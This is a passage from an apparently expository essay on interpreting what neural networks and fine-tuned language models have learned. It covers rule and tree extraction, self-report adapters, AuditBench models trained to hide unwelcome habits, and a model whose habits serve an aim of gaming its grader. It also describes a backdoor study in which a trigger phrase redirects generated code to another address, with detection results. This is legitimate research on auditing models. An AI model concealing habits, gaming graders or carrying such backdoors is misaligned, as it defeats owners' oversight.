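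The M-of-N rules matched the network's answer on 99% of the training examples in the promoter problem and 93% in the other. But when the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% and 31% of the time, respectively. These two lower figures probably rest on few cases, since the networks made few mistakes on their training examples. Still, the rules were a poor guide to the robot's mistakes, which are largely what an owner reads them to find.

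The rules were about as accurate as the networks on new examples, and sometimes more accurate. Towell and Shavlik think that dropping the small weights removes accidental patterns that the network picked up in training. A biologist looking for a good theory of promoters would welcome this, but an owner who plans to run the network instead of the rules also needs to know about the accidental patterns.

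### Querying the network

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik present TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an answer) from a trained network. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it doesn't have to interpret units and works with any network, regardless of how it was built or trained.

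TREPAN first runs the network on the training examples and records the network's outputs in place of the correct answers. It then looks for the question that best separates those outputs, which may be an M-of-N question, and splits the examples accordingly. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of examples as the branches multiply, but TREPAN can make more by drawing random inputs that satisfy all the conditions on a branch and running the network on them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

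To decide which branch to extend next, it calculates

priority = share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

Suppose 40% of cases reach one branch, where the tree matches the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches only half the time. The priorities are 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN extends the second branch first. It stops extending a branch once nearly all cases there get the same answer, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, 15 questions in the experiments.

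One weakness is that TREPAN draws each input separately, from the values that input took in the training data. This can produce combinations that never occur, such as a dinner party with nobody at home, and the tree may then include questions that deal with them.

Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on new cases from four problems, including the diagnosis of heart disease. The trees had 9 to 12 questions on average and matched the networks in 86% to 96% of cases. They were also more accurate than trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, TREPAN's tree 81.8% and C4.5's tree 71.0%.

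### Proving a rule about the network

Since TREPAN tests only a sample of cases, its tree could be wrong about the rest. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes validity interval analysis, a way to prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. The method works with ranges of values instead of single cases.

For example, we can check the cup robot's rule "leave full cups alone" by setting "empty" to 0 and letting the other two inputs take any value from 0 to 1. The total then lies between about −1.0 and −0.3. It is never positive, which proves the rule without checking each situation. For "clear empty cups", the total lies between about −0.5 and 0.2, so the proof fails. The total reaches the lower end in a real situation, when the cup is empty, it is after eight and the owner is out, and this refutes the rule.

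In a network with several layers, the method starts by assuming that the rule is false, meaning that the inputs lie within the rule's ranges but the output falls on the wrong side. It passes these ranges forwards and backwards through the layers. At each layer it shrinks each range to the values that fit the others, using linear programming, a standard way to find the largest and smallest values that a set of constraints allows. If the ranges are incompatible, no exception exists and the rule is proved. Otherwise, the rule may be neither proved nor disproved. Because the method handles each layer separately, it allows some combinations of values that can't occur, so it sometimes fails to prove a true rule. Checking rules is hard in general, so any fast method is likely to miss some true rules in this way.

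Thrun's program finds a rule by starting from a single case, for which the rule is trivially true, and widening the ranges for as long as the proof still succeeds. Thrun tested this on a network trained on 8,192 examples to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. The arm stood on a table, so joint positions that would put the tip below the table top were unsafe. One of the rules was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule is short enough to say aloud and covers 17.1% of all joint positions.

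The first ten rules together covered 30.2% of positions on average, a hundred covered 47.8%, a thousand 61.6% and ten thousand 84.4%. The rules became narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, which is curved, so no finite number of them would cover everything. An owner would therefore have simple rules for positions well clear of the table and a very long list for those close to it, where a collision is most likely. The proofs also apply only to the network, so if it is wrong about where the tip will be, the arm can follow a proved rule and still hit the table.

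### Accuracy, fidelity and length

Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. Fidelity measures how often the rules agree with the network, whether or not the network is right, while accuracy measures how often the rules give the right answer. The table of reported figures uses the length of the rules as a proxy for comprehensibility, a third measure.

| Method and problem | Accuracy of rules (network) | Fidelity | Length |
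|---|---|---|---|
| M-of-N, promoters | no significant difference | 99% | 9 rules |
| M-of-N, second DNA problem | no significant difference | 93% | not stated |
| TREPAN, heart disease | 81.8% (84.5%) | 94.1% | 11.8 questions |
| TREPAN, promoters | 87.6% (90.6%) | 85.7% | 9.2 questions |
| TREPAN, protein-coding DNA | 91.4% (94.1%) | 92.4% | 10.0 questions |
| TREPAN, voting records | 90.8% (92.2%) | 95.9% | 11.2 questions |
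| Interval analysis, robot arm | not stated | exact where a rule applies | 10,000 rules for 84.4% of positions |

The M-of-N fidelities were measured on training examples and TREPAN's on new ones, and the two studies used different sets of promoters, so the 99% and 85.7% for promoters are not comparable. TREPAN's promoter tree matched the correct labels slightly more often than it matched the network's predictions, so judging the tree by its accuracy would overrate it as a description of the network.

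Length is only a rough guide to comprehensibility. Craven and Shavlik count questions and symbols because they find comprehensibility itself hard to measure. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) raises the same doubt about counting a tree's end points, since people may find a larger tree with clear conditions easier to read than a smaller one with obscure conditions. Asking people could help settle the matter, but Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants.

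Shorter rules are usually less faithful to the network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured this loss of fidelity one layer at a time in networks that recognise images. For each unit, they searched for the M-of-N rule that best predicted whether it would be active, given the units in the layer below. They could adjust how heavily the search penalised long rules. They counted the conditions in a rule after writing it out with only "and" and "or".

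For one unit in a network that recognises clothing, the search first found a 5-of-13 rule, which has 6,435 conditions when written out. With a mild penalty on length, it found a 3-of-4 rule, which has 12 conditions when written out. With a heavy penalty, it found a single condition, which made about five times as many errors as the 5-of-13 rule.

The trade-off between simple and accurate rules varied greatly between layers. In the last layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, penalizing complexity cut the rules' complexity from 0.7 to 0.06, on a logarithmic scale where 1 is the maximum, while agreement with the network fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. In the layer before it, even the most complex M-of-N rules left substantial errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many inputs there each matter too little to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. A more thorough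 search might find better rules. When the researchers instead trained one network's earlier layers to reconstruct images, they found no accurate rules of any length for its last layer.

The good result for last layers is less useful to an owner than it looks, because the rules refer to units that have no names, as in "if at least two of these three units are active, the digit is a 7". To explain those units, someone would have to use rules from the lower layers, where the rules are worst, and the errors would add up from layer to layer.

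### Turning a policy into a tree

A robot's actions affect which situations it meets next. If a decision tree trained to copy a network's policy (its way of choosing an action in each situation) makes one mistake, it may end up in a situation the network never got into, for which the tree had no training examples.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that deals with this by letting the tree act during training. The network acts first, and VIPER fits a tree to its choices. Then the tree acts, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached and fits a new tree to all the data so far. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would hurt performance more. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's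 position matters much more just before the ball arrives than while the ball is far away.

In Pong, a tree with 31 nodes (questions and end points) was enough to break even with the opponent. Winning by 20 points took 127 nodes, and winning by the maximum of 21 took 769. An earlier algorithm that ignored how much each mistake mattered needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Tree size depends even more on the task than on the algorithm. Three nodes were enough to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, while a simulated running robot called half-cheetah took 9,757 nodes to get within about 4% of the network's score. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* capped its trees at a size of 1,024, and its half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898. The two half-cheetah results came from different networks, so they aren't directly comparable, but both suggest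 that a tree that runs well would be too large to read.

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. In a simplified version of Pong, their 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a checking program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which it could miss the ball. They added one question at the top of the tree to handle it, and the program then proved that the tree never loses. An owner could correct a lesson in the same way. However, the original network didn't have this flaw, so the tree didn't match the network on this point, and the repair helps only if the robot runs the tree.

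People may still be unable to follow such trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always look up which conditions in a VIPER tree led to an action, but nobody can work through a deep tree in their head. It proposes policies written as programs that people can edit instead. The trees could be somewhat smaller, because VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). For a simple household device, a small tree may be enough. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) tested trees with 3 to 31 questions, and their performance approached that of the original network as the number of questions grew.

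Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted decision trees from networks that control groups of simulated drones. The trees matched the networks' choices 97.9% of the time. If the mismatches are spread evenly, each drone's tree would differ from its network about four times in a flight of 200 steps. The largest trees had about 4,200 questions per drone, too many for a person to read, but a program could check them. It calculated a collision risk of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Test flights with the original networks gave nearly the same figure.

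The 97.9% match also depended on people choosing which quantities the trees' rules could use. With only the drones' raw readings, such as position and speed, the trees matched the networks 78.2% of the time. Adding 50 quantities that Farooq and Iqbal had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised the match to 97.9%.

### Building the readable model first

If a tree is good enough to run in place of the network, it may be simpler to build a readable model from the start. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the model. Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs already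 mean something, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests.

Of the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 79 extract rules after training, 71 build rules or other knowledge into the training, and 123 combine networks and symbols in one system. The last two groups have grown quickly since 2020, while work on extraction has levelled off.

AIhub's *TELL* (2025) describes a network layer whose rules can be read directly from its weights. Its inputs must be 0 or 1 and its weights positive, so switching an input on can never lower the total. With weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5, the rule is that the total is positive if the first input is on or if both of the others are. A program finds such combinations by starting from the largest weight. The rule matches the weights exactly, but it can be very long if many small weights have to add up. Because no input can count against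 an action, the cup robot would need separate inputs for "owner in the room" and "owner out".

In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie train an ordinary network, fit a decision tree to its answers, and turn the tree's rules into a second, readable network that computes only those rules. They then measure how much each rule contributes and drop the least useful ones. On a breast cancer dataset, this reduced 14 rules to 4, with six conditions each on average, and the final network was right 92% of the time, compared with 94% for the original. On a diabetes dataset, the final network had 8 rules and was right 73% of the time, compared with 77% for the original.

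Alsowail and colleagues do not report fidelity for either set of rules, and some of their pruning probably lowered it. On the breast cancer data, removing three of the 14 rules raised accuracy from 89% to 92%. This may have made the rules better at diagnosing cancer but less faithful to the first network. The loss of fidelity does no harm if the clinic uses the second network, because that network's answers always match its rules.

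The main reply to Rudin is that programs that learn rules need features extracted from images, not the images themselves. The breast cancer rules refer to measurements such as the average radius of the cell nuclei, which someone had already taken from images. VIPER's Pong tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the pixels on the screen. A household robot therefore still needs a network to turn its camera images into labels such as "empty cup".

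A common compromise is to use a network to label what is in the camera image and readable rules to choose the action. The owner could then read "clear empty cups" and be sure that the robot applies it, but the network still determines which cups count as empty. If a lesson changes the network, the robot may start clearing half-full cups even though its printed rule stays the same.

### Describing a change

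Extraction describes a network at the end of training, but the owner wants to know what last night's training would change. An engineer could extract rules before and after the update and compare them. This works well for the cup robot, because the owner would see at once that a complaint about one full cup had also stopped the robot from clearing empty cups in the evening.

With larger networks, extraction errors make it hard to see what an update changed. Suppose the trees extracted before and after the update each match their network 97.9% of the time, as Farooq and Iqbal's did. Even if the update changed nothing, the two trees could disagree in up to 4.2% of cases. A real change affecting 1% of cases could easily be indistinguishable from these errors.

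A more direct method would be to run the old and new networks on the same inputs and grow a tree that predicts where they differ. TREPAN could do this with few modifications, since it needs only the networks' answers. But a lesson may change very few decisions. If it changes one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases will miss the change about nine times out of ten.

Towell and Shavlik came closer to an account of learning, because their networks started out as rules. Comparing the original rules with the extracted ones showed what training had changed. The original promoter rules required every listed DNA letter to match. After training, the rules accepted a partial match and no longer included conditions about the twist of the DNA. Towell and Shavlik also planned a version that would periodically regroup the weights during training, so that people could read the rules at any stage. An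 owner could use something like this to inspect each lesson if the robot's network began as rules and its units kept their meanings.

Even a perfect comparison would leave out part of the explanation. The rule "Clear empty cups before eight when the owner is in the room" doesn't include the approval or the objection, how the robot interpreted them, or any reason for the owner to want the rule.

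## Training a model to report what it has learned

Language models produce sentences, so a more direct way to find out what one has learned is to ask it. Its answer, called a self-report, helps an owner only if it depends on what the fine-tuning did to the weights, because a model can also produce a sensible answer from general knowledge about models like itself.

The main experiments use language models, which write text, rather than robots. A robot whose network outputs only movements can't answer questions, so its owner would need a second system to interpret the network.

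### Self-reports that nobody trained

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on data that implied a fact without stating it. In one task, the examples gave only distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions. Models fine-tuned only on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. When the data contained only pairs of numbers, models could write down the function connecting them if it was simple, such as *x* + 14 or 3*x* + 2.

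The models did this without writing out any reasoning first. In some cases they succeeded after fine-tuning but failed when the same kind of examples were given in the prompt. The ability was unreliable, though, particularly in smaller models learning complicated structures. *Connecting the Dots* found GPT-4 better at it than GPT-3.5, but both models are now old.

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding for habits. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to make risky decisions. When asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "risk-seeking". The same paper describes a more demanding experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using random weights, which set how much each attribute of an option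 should count. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. The cup robot's equivalent would be to report how much emptiness counts for clearing a cup and how much a late hour counts against it.

Self-reports can also track both a change in a model's behavior and its reversal. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make a model broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first step than before it or after the second.

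A very small update can teach a model a habit and how to report it accurately. A LoRA adapter changes a matrix of weights by adding the product of two thin matrices, and the adapter's rank is the width of those matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a rank-1 adapter has only 8,192. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a single rank-1 adapter could reliably produce both a habit and an accurate self-report of it. Adding one fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the effect.

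This suggests that fine-tuning on risky choices may push the model's activity in a direction it already uses to represent risk, which would make both risky choices and the word "risk-seeking" more likely. The self-report would depend on the update, as an owner wants, but it would work only for habits that already have a direction and a word. A habit like "clears empty cups before eight if the owner is in the room" probably has neither. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the ability was specific to each domain, with a separate representation for each task, so success with lotteries is weak evidence that a model could report what it has learned about clearing cups.

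### Teaching one adapter to report on many copies

If models have some ability to describe their habits, training might make it dependable. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning, which works as follows:

1. Choose a habit and a phrase that names it, for example a fondness for Harry Potter.
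2. Instruct a language model to behave that way and record its answers to many prompts.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on these answers, so that the habit moves into the weights.
4. Repeat this for other habits to get thousands of copies, each with a phrase that names its habit.
5. Train one adapter that makes every copy answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" with the right phrase.
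6. Add the adapter to copies that played no part in its training, and compare their answers with their habits.

Step 5 minimises this loss:

L(A) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(*y*ᵢ,ₜ | *q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ,₁ … *y*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ ; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

Mᵢ ⊕ A is the *i*-th of *n* copies with the adapter A added, *q*ᵢ is the question, and *y*ᵢ,ₜ is the *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer. P is the probability the copy assigns to this token, given the question and the earlier tokens. The loss measures how improbable the correct answers are, averaged over the copies. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 adds about 0.80 to the sum. If both probabilities rise to 0.99, it adds only 0.02. Training changes the adapter but not the copies.

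Every copy gets the same question and the same adapter, so only the update indicates which answer is right. An adapter that ignored the update would produce the same answer for every copy and would nearly always be wrong. The training therefore penalises sentences that don't vary with the weights, which partly solves the problem with the sentence about empty cups.

In the first test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 copies, each of which worked a different topic into its answers only if the user's message opened with a particular three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored each guess at the topic from 1 to 5 by how close it came to the true one. On Qwen3-4B, one of the models tested, the adapter averaged 4.76, while asking the copies directly averaged 1.21. Asking each copy twenty ordinary questions and having another model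 guess the topic from the replies averaged only 1.38. When the questions opened with the right code, this method did about as well as the adapter, so testing can find such a habit if the tester already knows when it appears.

The second test used copies fine-tuned on news. For each copy, a language model wrote 100 stories about a single event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and spread the content of one headline across each story without ever stating it. Another adapter learned to supply the headline. It did well on new copies, but neither adapter was any use for the other's task:

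| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Copies with a favourite topic | Copies trained on news |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Simply asking | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to the small size and narrow range of their training data. The failure matters to an owner whatever its cause, because nobody knows in advance what kind of thing a household lesson will change. A reporter trained on lessons about cups might fail to produce a useful description of a lesson that changed how the robot treats visitors.

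The adapter's reports were also incomplete, because they named the topic but not the condition that brought it out. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name that condition, a three-digit code, it failed on all 100 test copies in each of five models. They suspect that this task is harder in principle. The model only has to set off some version of the habit to name a topic, but to name the code it has to work backwards from a detector to the input that the detector responds to, which can be as hard as finding a password from a scrambled version of it. An arbitrary number may be an unusually hard condition, and "when guests are present" might be easier.

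### More habits, larger models and false reports

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the same idea to a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and to eight kinds of habit. One copy of the model mentioned tidal pools in any context, another always chose the cheapest home, and another played a safety-minded medical expert. Many of the labels included a condition, as in "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

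They also added a second stage of training to discourage invented reports. The adapter produced several reports on copies not used in the first stage, and a language model scored each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The second stage trained the adapter on pairs of these reports, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The better report had to score at least 7, and the worse one at least 2 points lower. Other pairs matched the true description of a copy with a description of an unrelated habit.

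The main test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models, each of which had one of 14 unwelcome habits and had been further trained not to admit it. A language model acting as investigator questioned each model with the help of one tool and submitted ten guesses. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. This is an achievement, given how different these models were from those in the adapter's training. But the result is still far from an account that an owner could sign, since the owner would get ten guesses about what the model had learned, and 41% of the time all ten would be wrong.

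Larger models did better. In the Qwen3 family, new copies with an adapter named their habits 37.7% of the time when the model had 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% of the time when it had 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more kinds of habit also helped, but mostly with new copies whose habits were of those same kinds. For these copies, going from one kind to seven raised the rate from 20.5% to 64.4% in the 14-billion-weight model. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five, and then stopped improving.

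One test model had dozens of habits that all served a single aim, to get high scores from the program that had graded its answers during training. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits over 100 questions, including one it had never practised, compared with 2 without the adapter. But it never mentioned the aim. Suppose a robot clears cups, straightens cushions and turns off lamps because it has learned that a room that looks unused earns approval. An owner told only about these three habits might be happy with all of them, and would not expect the robot to put away a half-finished jigsaw.

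False reports are a bigger problem for everyday use. When Shenoy and colleagues added the adapter to models that had none of the habits used to train it, it still tended to report some of those habits. This was worst in the base model, which had no lesson to report. A robot might therefore report a lesson when it had learned nothing. Its engineer could probably remove some of the false reports by also running the adapter on the robot as it was before the lesson and discarding any report that appeared both times.

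The adapter's reports also depend on the mix of habits it was trained on. When that mix included harmless roleplay, the adapter identified harmful habits in one group of AuditBench models at an average rate of 25.6%, down from 40.5% without the roleplay. Shenoy and colleagues think that so many harmless examples biased the adapter toward reporting harmless habits. The tested models were the same in both cases, so the reports depended partly on what the adapter had learned about models in general.

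Another difficulty is that, in both studies, the correct answer for a copy was the habit the researchers had meant to implant. Some copies in the study by Shenoy and colleagues never showed their rare habit when tested, but the researchers kept them in the training set because removing them made little difference to the results. For these copies, the adapter learned to give a report that described the training data rather than the behaviour. For the cup robot, "clears empty cups" would have been such a report.

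In the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter in every layer, and even a fixed vector added in one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mainly brings out an ability the model already has. They do not claim that it makes the model introspect in the strict sense, which would require access to facts about itself that its training data could not supply.

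### Side effects that nobody planned

Owners often worry most about changes that the training was not meant to make. For example, a model fine-tuned on ordinary customer-service conversations might also become more willing to help with fraud. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues trained adapters to report such changes. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own purposes, rather than implanting habits themselves.

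This avoids the difficulty with labels, because the correct answer comes from measured behaviour. Yoshida and colleagues put 1,523 risky requests to each model and its base model. The requests fell into 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and political persuasion. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful help, and the shift in a category was

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the base model

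A shift of less than 0.08 in either direction counted as "largely unchanged". Shifts from 0.08 up to 0.60 counted as slightly safer or riskier, and shifts of 0.60 or more as substantially safer or riskier. The adapter had to give the matching label when asked, for example, how the model's caution had changed for weapons-related requests.

Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter's design. In earlier designs, each layer of the model sums the outputs of the base weights, the fine-tuning, and the reporting adapter. The reporting adapter computes its output from the layer's input and has no direct access to the fine-tuning's output there. Their delta-aware adapter receives the outputs of the base weights and the fine-tuning as separate inputs, so it can compare them.

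They tested the adapters on models and categories left out of training. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a verdict from the model's internal activity without generating text. The scores in the table average the results for two base models on four measures. Two of the measures are plain accuracy, and the other two give rare verdicts as much weight as common ones.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
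|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Always the commonest verdict | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Asking the model directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Asking the models directly was worse than guessing. The adapters did much better, but the results in the last column, which comes closest to an owner's situation, are disappointing. When the only possible verdicts were "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier", the delta-aware adapter was right 56.3% of the time in one base model and 51.9% in the other, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common verdict.

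The probe did nearly as well as the adapters and sometimes better, so a correct verdict doesn't require self-knowledge. Unlike the probe, the adapters can also write. In a second task they wrote longer reports of how the model's replies had changed, and a language model compared these with reference reports based on the replies. Both kinds of adapter did far better than the unaided models, and the delta-aware adapter did best throughout.

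### Where the verdict comes from

Yoshida and colleagues then studied how the model produces its verdict. They chose ten pairs of fine-tuned models. In each pair, one model had become safer in some category and the other riskier, and both reported this correctly for all 50 wordings of the question. They gave both models the same question, began the answer with "I became slightly", and measured how strongly each model favoured "safer" or "riskier" as the next word. Then they replaced the activity of single components in the first model with activity from the second, much as Nikankin and colleagues did between arithmetic prompts, and measured how far the first model's answer moved towards the second's.

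Swapping the output of the base weights in late layers, just before the verdict, had the largest effects. Swapping the combined output of the fine-tuning and the reporting adapter had much less effect. The verdict still depended on the lesson, though, because the lesson changed what the base weights received as input. These weights are identical in both models and contain nothing about either lesson, but their outputs differ when their inputs differ. The question was the same, so the inputs to the late layers could differ only because the fine-tuning had already altered the activity in earlier layers.

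In these ten pairs, a different update led to a different sentence, and the experiment traced the difference through the model. This is partial evidence that the reports are faithful. The experiment did not show that the activity behind the word "riskier" also makes the model give riskier help. When a model answers a question about weapons-related requests, it is not handling such a request. The verdict could rest on another effect of the fine-tuning, such as a chatty style, which tends to go with weaker refusals in published models. The verdict would then often be right, but it would be wrong for a chatty model that still refused.

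One could test this by weakening a model's refusals without altering its style, then checking whether the report changes. The ten pairs also included only models that answered correctly every time, so they provide no evidence about how the wrong verdicts arise.

The delta-aware adapter seems to draw more directly on what the model learned. When the researchers swapped in only the fine-tuning's output from another model, the verdict moved towards that model's verdict more strongly than it did with the ordinary adapter. The ordinary adapter's effects were small and sometimes went the wrong way. This is some reason to prefer the delta-aware design even where it scores no higher.

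### Reading the change in the weights from outside

A model that reports on itself uses the same weights that training has just changed, a problem that a separate reader avoids. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of a weight change and a few sentences on its intended purpose. The reader had to find anything the change did beyond that purpose, much as an owner has to find anything an update does beyond what they agreed to.

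The updates came from a small model, Gemma 3 270M, which Bulut fine-tuned to write code for web requests. Some of the updates also contained a rule that if the task included a certain phrase, such as "This is for the Beech trial", the code would contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

A fixed program writes the summary without running any text through the model. It takes each of the 115 tokens that occur in the correct answers to six example tasks and feeds the token's vector into the last feed-forward block (a small network inside the final layer) of both the old and the new model. It scores the difference between the two outputs against every token in the vocabulary, then lists five tokens that the update makes more likely where the model is about to write the original token. It also counts how many of 22 ordinary updates do the same. One row of a summary showed that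 the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", and that none of the 22 ordinary updates did. A second table lists the tokens that line up with the main directions of the weight change in all layers.

The reader, GPT-6 Astra, flagged 40 of 47 updates that contained the rule and described the change of address correctly in all 40. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 updates without an extra rule. When the instructions said that the change of address was intended, it flagged 1 of the 47.

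Bulut also tested whether the verdicts came from the evidence. The reader flagged none of the 47 when the rows that showed the rule were removed from the summary, and 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. A reader that was guessing from what updates of this kind tend to contain would not have reacted so differently. Most explanations of networks are never checked this directly, but the test only connects the verdict to the summary, which leaves out most of the weight change.

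The method found none of the 48 adapters that contained the rule, partly because adapters of the kinds tested leave the last feed-forward block unchanged, so the first table is empty. It also never found a rule that changed only one character of the address. A short script that looked for unexpected words in the same summary did almost as well as the language model, and the difference could have been chance. The reader did better when it was given a list of the tokens that had become more likely, made by running both models on the six example tasks. It then flagged 46 of the 47 updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. An engineer who can run the robot's network should therefore do so.

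The summary also has the same gap as the reports from Goel and colleagues' adapter. It can show that the update favours "invalid", but not that this happens only when the task mentions the Beech trial, because the program analyses single tokens and not the phrases before them. Two very different methods found the effect of a rule more easily than its condition.

### Turning activity into text

Another kind of outside reader works on the model's activity, the numbers that its units produce while it processes a particular text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work as a pair. The verbaliser receives the activity at one point in a text and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to recover the activity. Training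 rewards the pair for a small error:

L = average of ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activity, *z* is the description, and R(*z*) is the reconstruction. To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activity. A share of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. Their pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

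This design is attractive because nobody has to know the right description in advance. Goel, Shenoy and their colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of copies with known habits, and their adapters did badly on kinds of habit that were not in their training data. An autoencoder needs only activity, which any model produces in unlimited amounts. If two activities differ in an important way, their descriptions must differ too, or the reconstructor could not reproduce both.

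But the loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early runs that started from an untrained verbaliser, the text sometimes turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the verbaliser to produce ordinary summaries of the text the model was processing. The descriptions then stayed readable but still contained false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. If the king belongs to that dynasty, the reconstructor can probably still produce nearly the right activity, so training does little to correct the mistake. Claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be true.

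More training alone doesn't fix this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do but also gain more details that nothing in the text supports. A training signal that instead rewards descriptions for distinguishing between whole ranges of possible activity kept them useful and limited the growth in unsupported details.

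There is some evidence that the descriptions capture things that affect behaviour. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line indicated that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. When they added it strongly enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, most often to end in "mouse" or "house".

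An engineer can get closer to describing what a model has learned, and not just its activity at one moment, by subtracting the old model's activity from the new model's on the same text and putting the difference into words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this method and finds that an autoencoder trained for the original model still works with little loss on lightly fine-tuned versions. An owner's engineer might therefore not have to train a new autoencoder after every lesson.

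Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their method on a model with dozens of habits and one underlying aim, built with the same recipe as the model whose aim the introspection adapter failed to identify. A language model acted as the investigator, questioning the target and reading descriptions of its activity. It was able to find the aim without seeing any of the target's training data. The descriptions did not help it find significantly more of the individual habits, which the introspection adapter had reported well. The two results can't be compared directly, because the target models differed and only this investigator could follow up its own leads. When the autoencoder read activity from a later layer, its descriptions mentioned specific habits but not the aim.

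### Whether the reader only rewrites its input

The usual objection to such readers is called text inversion. A model's activity contains a good deal of information about the text it has just read, so a verbaliser could recover that text and comment on it as anyone who had read it might, without describing what the model makes of it. A verbaliser that did this with a lesson would be like the observer in the kitchen, who would say that the owner wants empty cups cleared no matter what the robot's weights had become.

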